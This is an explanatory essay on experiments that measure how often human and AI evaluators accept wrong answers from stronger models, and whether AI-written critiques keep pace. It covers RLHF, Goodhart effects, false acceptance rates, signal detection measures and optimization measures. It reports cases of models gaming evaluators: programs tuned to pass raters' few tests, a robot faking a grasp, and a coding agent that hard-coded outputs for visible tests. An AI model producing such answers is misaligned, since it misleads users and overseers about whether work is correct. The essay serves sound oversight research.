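# Designing experiments that measure how often stronger AI models get wrong answers past human and AI evaluators

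## The question and the parts of the experiment

Companies train AI models partly by having people, or AI systems standing in for people, judge the models' answers. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that judges approve. Approved answers are usually correct, but when a judge accepts a wrong one, training may make the model better at producing wrong answers of that kind. Researchers have begun to measure how often judges accept wrong answers, whether they do so more often with stronger models, and whether giving judges AI-written help is enough to offset any increase.

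Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe a small case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a programming exercise, people line up at a cinema to buy a 25-ruble ticket each, and every person holds a single bill of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with no money, and the program must determine whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and give the right change. A model wrote an incorrect program. A rater with Python experience had ten minutes to check it, wrote five tests, and approved the program after it passed all five. An earlier version of the model had also failed the exercise, but its program looked up the bills of people two places ahead in line even when nobody was there, and the rater easily spotted the mistake.

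The later version of the model had been trained further on a reward that imitated raters' approval. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program received the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its exercise. The reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as raters correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). After training, the model solved barely more exercises than before. But on exercises that both versions got wrong, raters accepted 47.9% of the later version's programs, compared with 29.6% of the earlier version's.

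### How training on approval works

The policy is the model being trained, whose outputs are judged. The evaluator is whoever or whatever accepts or rejects those outputs, and a rater is a human evaluator. The usual method of training a policy on human judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and simulated robots to move by asking non-experts which of two short stretches of behavior they preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

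A small amount of human feedback is enough because a second model extends it. Raters first compare pairs of outputs. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives any output a score, so that the output a rater preferred tends to score higher. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one output to the other. The policy then produces outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This cycle repeats many times, and it checks whether outputs are correct only to the extent that the scores reflect correctness.

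The evaluator can be a human, an AI model or a program. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines in which AI judges replace human raters, and others in which a program, such as a math checker or a set of unit tests, assigns the reward. In each, the policy is trained to maximize a proxy reward, a score that stands in for correctness.

Best-of-*n* sampling also optimizes for a proxy reward, but without changing the policy's parameters. It draws *n* outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. There is no selection when *n* is 1, and selection gets stronger as *n* increases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used values of *n* up to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

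Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far either method has moved a policy from its starting point. They take outputs from the optimized policy, divide each output's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on *n* and is about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000. Many pipelines subtract a penalty proportional to the divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. KL divergence has a serious limit as a measure of optimization, because equal divergences do not mean equal optimization pressure when the methods differ. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-*n*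 for the same improvement.

### Why an imperfect reward invites exploitation

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The familiar version is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

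The mildest of the several ways this can happen is regressional Goodhart, which requires only noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the true quality *X* plus an independent error *Z*, both normally distributed. Choosing outputs with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for large positive errors, and each extra point of proxy score brings on average Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)) points of quality. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. This is not very dangerous, since quality still rises on average as the score does.

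Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the ground truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized policies against the imitations. The true score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a stage they called overoptimization. Well-behaved noise of the kind just described cannot produce a fall. One possible explanation is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the policy to outputs so unlike ordinary ones that the old correlation between score and quality no longer holds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether further optimization is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that a long tail makes harm more likely.

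The programs in the study by Wen and colleagues look like a case of this sort. Passing a few simple tests is decent evidence that a program is right if it was written without pressure to pass such tests, but poor evidence if it was written under that pressure. In one exercise, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its layout was clear enough that raters could easily find the error.

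A policy can exploit a reward model without fooling a person. If it produces gibberish that scores highly, anyone who reads the gibberish will reject it. An output that also fools the person is more troubling. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the 2017 experiments, describes an early case in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the human evaluators to be grasping it. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made the hand's position easier for the evaluators to judge.

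### Help for the evaluator, and whether it keeps pace

Visual cues such as white lines won't help a person check a long proof or a large codebase. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the general problem, scalable oversight, as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Several proposals address this problem by having AI assist the human judge.

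In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people train agents in stages. They train a first agent on tasks they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, reading and grading whole novels is slow, so assistants summarize the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar, each of which is easier than writing the book. Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, and they left open whether the mistakes of one stage grow larger in the next.

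Critiques are a simpler form of assistance, in which a model points out flaws in an output and the rater decides whether the flaws are real. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate for tasks too complicated to judge directly. Two models argue against each other, and a human picks the one that gave the most true and useful information.

None of this is worth much unless the help improves at least as fast as the policy's ability to get errors past the judge. The best-known claim that it does comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). People who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries of short texts. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Raters found nothing to criticize in over 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of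 the weakest models'. But the larger models' critiques of their own summaries improved faster still, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that the ability to critique "keeps up" with the ability to give convincing answers.

I would be wrong to lean on that conclusion very hard, and its own defenders do not.

Saunders and colleagues say they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental, and do not know whether it would hold if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning. Their models had learned by imitating human examples, so the comparison varied model size but did not test the effect of pressure to win approval. Some of the summaries in which raters found no flaw were presumably better, while others may have had flaws that were better hidden, and we cannot tell which from the raters' verdicts.

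Later evidence is less encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics can invent problems, and cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which the overseer's success rate fell under every protocol as the overseen system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Yet safety arguments already depend on them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a case for trusting an AI research agent, and one of its four main claims is that an agent that does well at debate is mostly honest.

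### What "deception" means here

The rater in the cinema case accepted a wrong program. For measurement, "deception" only has to mean that the evaluator accepts a wrong output. Whether the policy in any sense intended this is a separate question.

Other researchers also define deception by behavior, though more narrowly. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional definition from research on animals, which leaves out intent but still separates deception from hallucination, where a model gets its facts wrong. *AgentDecept* (2026) counts only statements that materially mislead the user about the task or the agent's actions, so a failed task alone does not qualify. A count of accepted errors makes neither distinction. It includes innocent bugs that the rater misses as well as fabricated quotations, because training rewards both and both harm the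 user. A high rate is therefore no evidence of dishonesty, since it could come entirely from innocent mistakes that are hard to see.

For a claim about intent, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) also asks for evidence that the model privately keeps an accurate picture of the truth while it misleads. In the cinema case, the experimenter would have to show that the policy could identify a line of customers on which its program fails. This result would have to hold when the question is asked in different ways because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, a language model's apparent beliefs shift easily with context, and models readily treat a described situation as a role to play.

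Even if the policy knew about the bug, that would not make the bug deliberate. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarizes a test by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent brings about an outcome intentionally if it would have chosen differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. To apply this test, one could guarantee approval whatever the policy submits and see whether the bug disappears. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran similar interventions on two families of open-weight models, using guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behavior that looked deceptive arose without the expected mechanism. In other tests, what the recipient knew causally affected the model's preference for misleading. Shkolnikov argues that even this does not establish that the model is an agent in the deception.

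### The smallest complete experiment

Earlier studies supply most of the parts of the experiment. Wen and colleagues compared two policies but gave their raters no AI assistance. Bowman and colleagues gave participants an AI assistant for exam questions and timed reading comprehension, but used a single fixed model. Their design, sandwiching, uses tasks on which the model is more capable than the participants and less capable than experts. The participants work without help from the experts, who only judge at the end how well the participants did. In the first trial, existing answer keys replaced the experts.

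The smallest complete experiment compares one model before and after a round of training on approval, with both versions answering the same questions. One fixed pool of raters judges the outputs under the same instructions and time limit, without being told which version wrote what. Each output goes at random to one rater who works alone and to another who also sees AI-written critiques of it, and no rater sees the same question twice. Every output also gets a gold label, the best available verdict on its correctness, from a source independent of both the raters and the critic, such as a full test suite or experts without a time limit. The false acceptance rate is the share of outputs marked wrong by the gold labels that the raters accepted, calculated for each version with and without critiques. The two unassisted rates show whether the trained version gets a larger share of its errors past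 people working alone. Subtracting the assisted rate from the unassisted one gives the assistance gain for each version. Comparing the change in that gain with the rise in the unassisted rate shows whether the assistance kept up.

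## Defining false acceptance and what it means for assistance to fall behind

Let s stand for policy strength, meaning either how capable the policy is or how hard developers have optimized it. F_U(s) is the false acceptance rate at strength s for raters who work alone, and F_A(s) is the rate for raters who see AI-written critiques. The assistance gain is the difference between them:

G(s) = F_U(s) − F_A(s)

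Suppose that moving to a stronger policy raises F_U from 40% to 60% and F_A from 30% to 40%. Raters with critiques now accept four in ten wrong outputs, up from three, even though the gain from critiques has doubled from 10 points to 20. A chart of the gain alone would look like an improvement. False acceptance among unaided raters rose by 20 points, and better critiques offset only 10 of those.

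In general, assistance falls behind when F_U grows by more than G does. Since G is F_U minus F_A, the growth in F_U minus the growth in G equals the growth in F_A. False acceptance therefore grows faster than assistance helps exactly when F_A rises with s, so data from the assisted raters are enough to test this.

The unassisted raters are still worth paying for, because without them nobody can tell why F_A rose. In the example, the critiques improved, but not enough to make up for the errors becoming harder to spot. F_A could also rise from 30% to 40% while F_U stayed at 40%. The errors would then be no harder to spot, but the gain would drop from 10 points to zero because the critiques had stopped helping. In that case, a developer would fix the critic.

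Keeping pace is also a fairly weak standard. If F_U rose from 40% to 60% while F_A stayed at 30%, assistance would have kept pace, but assisted evaluators would still accept three in ten wrong outputs.

### Percentage points or odds

Whether the gain from critiques grows or shrinks can depend on the scale. On a harder task, for example, a stronger policy might raise F_U from 80% to 95% and F_A from 50% to 70%. The gain then shrinks from 30 to 25 percentage points, but it roughly doubles when measured as a ratio of odds. With the weaker policy, the odds of accepting a wrong output are 4 to 1 without critiques and 1 to 1 with them, a ratio of 4. With the stronger policy, they are 19 to 1 and about 2.3 to 1, a ratio of about 8.

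Both calculations are right. Percentage-point differences are compressed near 100%, since a rate of 95% can rise by only five points, while odds have no upper limit. But percentage points are concrete, because they count how many of every hundred wrong outputs the critiques stop.

The claim that F_A rises does not depend on the choice of scale, because 70% is more than 50% on any scale that preserves order. Claims about the gain, such as "critiques help less with stronger policies", can depend on it, and so can comparisons between two kinds of assistance. The analysis plan has to fix the scale in advance, because an experimenter who picks it after seeing the data can sometimes get whichever answer looks better. An experimenter can also choose a scale without noticing by using logistic regression, where the interaction between assistance and policy strength measures a change in the odds ratio.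 The sign of that interaction can be the opposite of the change in percentage points. Percentage points are the better default here, with the odds ratio reported beside them when rates come close to 0% or 100%.

### How selection alone raises the rate

The false acceptance rate is calculated over wrong outputs only, and training changes which wrong outputs the policy produces. For example, a policy might answer one question many times, with 50% of its answers correct, 40% obviously wrong and 10% convincingly wrong. The evaluator accepts the correct and convincingly wrong answers and rejects the obviously wrong ones. Training then makes each accepted kind ten times as likely relative to the rejected kind.

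| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 78% |
| Obviously wrong, rejected | 40% | 6% |
| Convincingly wrong, accepted | 10% | 16% |
| False acceptance rate (accepted errors among wrong answers) | 20% | 71% |
| Accepted errors among accepted answers | 17% | 17% |

The policy makes the same convincing errors as before and has learned no new ones. Its false acceptance rate more than tripled largely because its obvious errors disappeared, as intended. This doesn't take much optimization, since best-of-3 sampling against the same evaluator produces almost exactly the same mix of answers. As selection gets stronger, correctness approaches 83% and the false acceptance rate approaches 100%.

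Adding critiques does not remove the effect. Suppose the critic exposes half of the convincing errors both before and after training. F_A then rises from 10% to 36%, so assistance has fallen behind by the definition above, even though the critic is no worse at exposing any given error.

For this reason, an experiment should also report accepted errors as a share of all outputs. In the example, that share rises from 10% to 16% for raters working alone and from 5% to 8% for raters with critiques. These increases are much smaller than those in the false acceptance rates. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. If wrong outputs fall from 50% to 10% of the total while the false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 60%, accepted errors fall from 10% to 6% of outputs, so fewer errors reach the user even though the evaluator catches a smaller share of them.

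Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training does worse than this kind of selection. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an automatic check as the evaluator. They hold an imperfect check fixed and assume that it accepts every correct output, so that all outputs are either correct, accepted errors or rejected. Let p be the share of outputs that the check accepts, which is also the average reward, and let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Correct outputs then make up p(1 − q) of the total. As training proceeds, a rising p adds correct outputs and a rising q removes them, so reward goes up while correctness goes down whenever

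p × (growth in q) > (1 − q) × (growth in p).

In the selection example, q stays at one in six and correctness can only improve. In a real network q can change, because all outputs depend on the same parameters and an update that favors one kind of answer also affects others. Moya and colleagues identify two effects. The first, which they call leakage, can raise or lower q, depending on whether the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. The second can only raise q, because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so training reinforces them more strongly as that share grows. In a small simulation, reward and correctness both rose when q started at 0.1. When q started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and when q started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

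They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to rewrite a string of digits according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because every prompt supplied a shortcut, this result doesn't show how far correctness would fall in ordinary training. An experimenter can't infer correctness from the false acceptance rate alone, since a rate close to 100% can occur when 83% of answers are correct, as in the selection example, or when about 2% are, as here.

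Moya and colleagues prove that the training record cannot show which accepted answers are wrong, because every logged prompt, output and reward would look the same if those answers were correct. Identifying the errors therefore requires information from outside the evaluator. When they added correctness labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers and used them to train against the errors, the same model reached 95.2% correctness.

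They aimed to reduce accepted errors as a share of all outputs rather than q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and with good reason, because q can fall while accepted errors rise. If acceptance rises from 30% to 80% of outputs while q falls from a third to a quarter, accepted errors double from 10% of all outputs to 20%.

### Stricter raters and more discerning raters

A critic that found fault with every output could bring F_A down to zero by leading raters to reject everything. Raters therefore have to judge correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so that the experiment can also measure the false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects.

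An automated checker's false acceptance and false rejection rates can be far apart. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies. In one, a language model checking solutions from the MATH-500 benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers on a different test set but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The reward model's false acceptance rate is about seventeen times lower, but the two checkers are much closer on Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The language model scores 0.50 and the reward model 0.59.

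If the evaluator's errors are random, J is the difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong outputs, which is the signal the policy learns from. The separate error rates still matter. In one of the surveyed experiments, on writing code, a policy trained with J at 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, against 20.8 with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting either both rates or J, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. An evaluator's error rates on a fixed set of old outputs may not be a good guide to its error rates on the outputs the policy produces later in training.

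Signal detection theory gives a more careful way to separate a rater who has become better at telling right from wrong from one who has merely become harder to please. In this model each output leaves the rater with some impression of how likely it is to be correct. Correct outputs leave better impressions on average, the two distributions overlap, and the rater accepts everything above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the model in this form to people working with automated aids. The criterion, c, describes where the threshold lies. With z as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve,

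d′ = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of correct outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

and a higher c means a stricter rater. (Researchers who count a rejected error as the "hit" get the opposite sign for c, as *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* warns.)

In the running example, critiques cut false acceptance for the weaker policy from 40% to 30%. Suppose that raters working alone accept 90% of correct outputs, which gives them a d′ of 1.53. If raters with critiques also accept 90% of correct outputs, their d′ is 1.81, and the critiques have helped them tell correct outputs from wrong ones. If they accept only 84%, their d′ is 1.52, practically the same as without critiques, and the 10-point drop in false acceptance comes from a stricter threshold that raters could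 have adopted on their own. An experiment that collects verdicts only on wrong outputs cannot distinguish these two cases.

People do respond to help in both ways. The Bad News Game is supposed to "inoculate" players against misinformation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of five experiments on such interventions, which found that the game made players more likely to call any tweet false but no better at telling true tweets from false ones. New data in the same article showed a similar pattern. Training intelligence analysts to recognize AI-generated images worked better. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that d′ rose by 0.36 with no significant shift in the criterion, even though the training session used 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have led analysts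 to call everything fake.

Automated aids for reading medical images are a closer parallel to critiques, and they can affect both quantities at once. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, more accurate aids raised d′ and made people more willing to report a cancer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that d′ was highest when the aid was correct, lower without an aid, and lowest when the aid was wrong. Similarly, an average gain from assistance could hide that good critiques help on some outputs while bad ones hurt on others.

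The measure d′ assumes that impressions of correct and wrong outputs vary equally. When they do not, a change of threshold can look like a change of sensitivity. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, researchers told airport screeners to flag bags more readily. The screeners' d′ fell, although their eyesight and training had not changed, while d_a, a variant that allows for unequal variation, stayed the same. Using d_a requires an estimate of how unequal the variation is, which researchers can get by asking raters for a confidence rating with every verdict. A smaller practical problem is that raters who judge only a few outputs may have rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. The face recognition study replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of judgments.

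AI judges need the same analysis. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all correct steps, no matter which model had written them, because it labeled almost everything "Correct". Experimenters can also test directly whether the signal detection model fits an AI judge. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this for language models that had to tell human texts from AI-written ones. It reversed the order of the answer options and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Both changes should move the threshold without affecting sensitivity.

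### Harder questions and matched questions

Stronger policies get more of the easy questions right, so a larger share of their remaining errors comes from hard questions, where raters may struggle too. This can raise the false acceptance rate even if no individual error becomes harder to spot. Suppose raters accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever policy wrote them. A weak policy whose errors are split equally between the two has a false acceptance rate of 40%. A stronger policy with 80% of its errors on hard questions has a rate of 52%.

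The usual fix is to compare policies only on questions that all of them get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did for their two versions. In the largest comparison of this kind, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems without access to the correct answers. The paper measured false acceptance only on problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, which might explain some of the leniency, but nearly all the judges showed the same general trend. Weak models contradicted themselves or made arithmetic errors, while strong models more often made one early mistake, such as missing a case, and reasoned consistently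 from it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of difficulty alone. On harder problems, the judges rejected more correct answers, often because they had tried to solve the problem themselves and got it wrong, but how often they accepted wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. So for AI judges on problems with short, checkable answers, the shift toward hard questions may distort false acceptance less than feared. Human raters under time pressure could easily behave differently. The study also compares separate models, so it does not show that training one model on a judge's approval produces the same rise.

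Matching drops every question that only one of the two policies fails. The remaining questions are unusually hard and unusually likely to have a wrong gold label, since a wrong label makes every correct answer count as an error. The two policies may also make very different numbers of errors on the same question. For example, a weak policy may fail it in 60 of 64 attempts and a strong one in only 1. An experimenter who samples several outputs per question should therefore calculate each policy's rate for each question and then average over questions. Otherwise, the two policies' averages will weight the questions differently.

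Matching also does not remove the effect of selection. The example in the table above uses a single question, so it is perfectly matched, but its false acceptance rate still rises from 20% to 71%. It makes sense to report both rates, because the matched rate is the better guide to whether a stronger policy's errors are harder to spot on the same questions, while the unmatched rate describes what raters will face when they judge that policy's work.

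### The agent score difference

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, instead propose measuring how much better an AI does with a judge when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. They run each question twice. The AI, which they call the agent, argues for the true answer in one run and for a false answer in the other, and each time the judge states a probability for the answer the agent argued for. The agent score difference is the logarithm of the true answer's probability minus the logarithm of the false answer's. If the judge gives the true answer 0.8 and the false answer 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

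They developed it because earlier debate experiments had scored oversight methods by the judge's accuracy, which can mislead badly. A judge who believes whatever the agent claims provides no oversight, yet would be over 90% accurate on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. The false acceptance rate avoids this flaw, since such a judge accepts 100% of wrong answers.

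In their experiments, Sudhir and colleagues replaced logarithms with a quadratic (Brier) score to avoid infinite values. This score equals twice the gap between the two probabilities. It is therefore similar to Youden's J, but uses degrees of belief instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Like J, it penalizes a judge who distrusts everything. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 out of 2. A judge who heard a single argument, the stand-in for ordinary human feedback, scored 1.23, no better than a judge who heard nothing. A judge who could question a lone AI consultant scored below 0.4. In debate, the true answer's advantage also tended to be larger when the agents were more persuasive.

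These early results come from 100 problems and one judge, GPT-4o-mini. The false answers came from a model instructed to invent plausible ones, and the dishonest agents were prompted to act that way. A policy trained to win approval might make quite different errors.

The agent score difference can also improve while false acceptance gets worse. Suppose that, with a stronger agent, the judge's belief in true answers rises from 0.70 to 0.95 and its belief in false ones rises from 0.40 to 0.50. True answers now have a larger advantage, but false answers are also more believable. The larger advantage matters more when the policy knows the right answer, because it gives the policy a stronger incentive to answer honestly. If the policy cannot find the right answer, it can only offer wrong ones, which the judge is now more likely to believe.

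## Making the policy stronger while the evaluator stays the same

The definitions above represent policy strength with a single variable, s, but an experimenter can increase it in several ways. One is to use a larger model from the same family. Models in a family usually share an architecture and most of their training data, so the larger one mainly knows more and reasons better, and switching to it doesn't optimize for this particular evaluator's approval. Training the policy for more reinforcement learning steps does optimize for that approval, and it can teach the policy to be right more often, to make errors that the evaluator misses, or both. The experimenter can also increase *n* in best-of-*n* sampling, which only selects from answers the policy already produces, so a convincing error has to appear among the *n* samples before the evaluator can select it.

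More inference-time steps let an agent revise its work many times, usually with feedback after each attempt. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, ranging from a parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. In one attempt at a C compiler, the agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, with the model's parameters unchanged, it wrote a program that recognized the visible test files and looked up stored outputs for them. The search procedure ranked candidates by visible score, so it chose this program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

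### Separating capability from optimization

Greater capability can narrow the gap between measured and real performance, while more optimization can widen it. In *SpecBench*, nearly every model did very well on the visible tests, but more capable models did better on the hidden ones, so the difference between the two scores shrank as capability rose. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents sped up 43 pieces of GPU code, using a benchmark that timed each piece in isolation. The real goal was faster training of a full model containing that code. The gap between the success rates on the benchmark and on the real goal grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. In the main study, longer search did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it, but under one search strategy the typical gap stayed roughly flat.

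A company's new model is often both larger than its predecessor and trained for longer, so comparing the two cannot show which change mattered. A size-by-steps grid can. The experimenter trains several sizes from one family against the same evaluator with the same recipe, saves a copy of each at the same steps, including step 0, and measures the false acceptance rate of every copy. Suppose the results are:

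| | Step 0 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Small policy | 30% | 45% |
| Large policy | 35% | 70% |

Comparing only the untrained small policy with the trained large one would show a 40-point rise without separating its causes. In the grid, size alone adds 5 points before training, training adds 15 points to the small policy, and the remaining 20 appear only when a large policy is also trained for a long time.

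A grid needs several checkpoints because policies of different sizes can peak at different times. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports experiments that held the reward model fixed and trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With a reward model that reasoned before judging, the 8-billion-parameter policy's quality peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the last recorded step. A comparison at step 320 would measure the largest policy after almost 200 steps of decline, even though its peak was the highest of any size. A learned reference model rated the quality, so these results are not evidence about human preferences.

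Other results suggest that larger policies give better answers overall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions against the same weak judge. That judge gave all three similar final scores, but a panel of three stronger models preferred the larger policies' answers. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rate of reward hacking fell with size but was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model with the better of two reward designs. None of these figures is a false acceptance rate, so they don't show whether the larger policies' remaining errors are harder to spot.

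Training a policy for every cell of a grid takes a lot of compute, especially with several seeds. A grid of model sizes against values of *n* needs no training, so it makes a sensible pilot, but it can't reveal errors that a policy would learn only through training.

### Measuring the amount of optimization

Step counts are hard to compare across training setups, because step 100 in one experiment may involve much more optimization than step 100 in another. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the onset of reward hacking shifts with model size, learning rate, the number of sampled outputs and the order of the prompts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that training on a random fifth of their data sped up the whole process.

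For best-of-*n*, the natural measure is *n* itself, which researchers usually convert to KL divergence with the formula

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula follows from ranking all possible outputs by proxy reward on a scale u from 0 to 1. The best of *n* independent draws has density *n*u^(*n*−1) at rank u, compared with 1 for a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives the formula.

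| *n* | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 4.55 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |

At larger values of *n*, each quadrupling adds about 1.4 nats and costs four times as many samples.

The formula, which also produced the best-of-*n* figures given earlier, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and give a simple case where the formula greatly overestimates the divergence. If a policy has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, best-of-*n* can at most make it always produce the preferred one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large *n* becomes. The formula is accurate when outputs have distinct scores and *n*² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Long answers usually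 meet this condition, but one-word answers often do not.

A yes-or-no evaluator causes the same problem even for long answers, because every accepted output gets the same score. In the previous section's selection example, the evaluator accepted 60% of the starting outputs. Once the sample contains an accepted output, drawing more changes nothing, so the divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. The formula would give 5.91 for *n* = 1,000. Best-of-*n* therefore needs an evaluator with graded scores to apply increasing pressure as *n* grows.

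KL divergence does not compare well across methods, partly because it grows differently in each. Gao and colleagues found that it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but only with log *n* in best-of-*n*. They also point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. A policy that starts writing every answer in a different tone may move many nats from its starting point without getting better at winning approval, while a small, well-aimed change can win more approval with little divergence. The measure works better within one method, and in Gao and colleagues' brief comparison of two policy sizes, true quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

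Gao and colleagues found that the two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between proxy and true scores, but its true score peaked higher. Proxy reward also stops being informative once it levels off, as it did for the three medical policies. It is safest to record all the measures that apply, choose the main one before seeing any results, and check whether the conclusion holds under another.

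### Policy strength or the gap between policy and evaluator

If false acceptance rises as the policy gets stronger, the cause may be the policy's strength itself or its lead over the evaluator. An experiment with a single fixed evaluator cannot distinguish these explanations, because every increase in the policy's strength increases its lead by the same amount.

A simple model shows what is missing. Let e be the evaluator's strength, measured on the same scale as s, and suppose that

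false acceptance = a + b × s − c × e

If only the gap matters, b equals c, and if only the evaluator matters, b is zero. An experiment with one evaluator can estimate b but not c. A flat curve would count against the gap explanation, but a rising one would not show whether improving the evaluator by the same amount would cancel the rise. Developers need to know this because they tend to improve their policies and AI judges together. The experiment therefore has to vary the evaluator as a second factor, with each policy trained separately against each evaluator.

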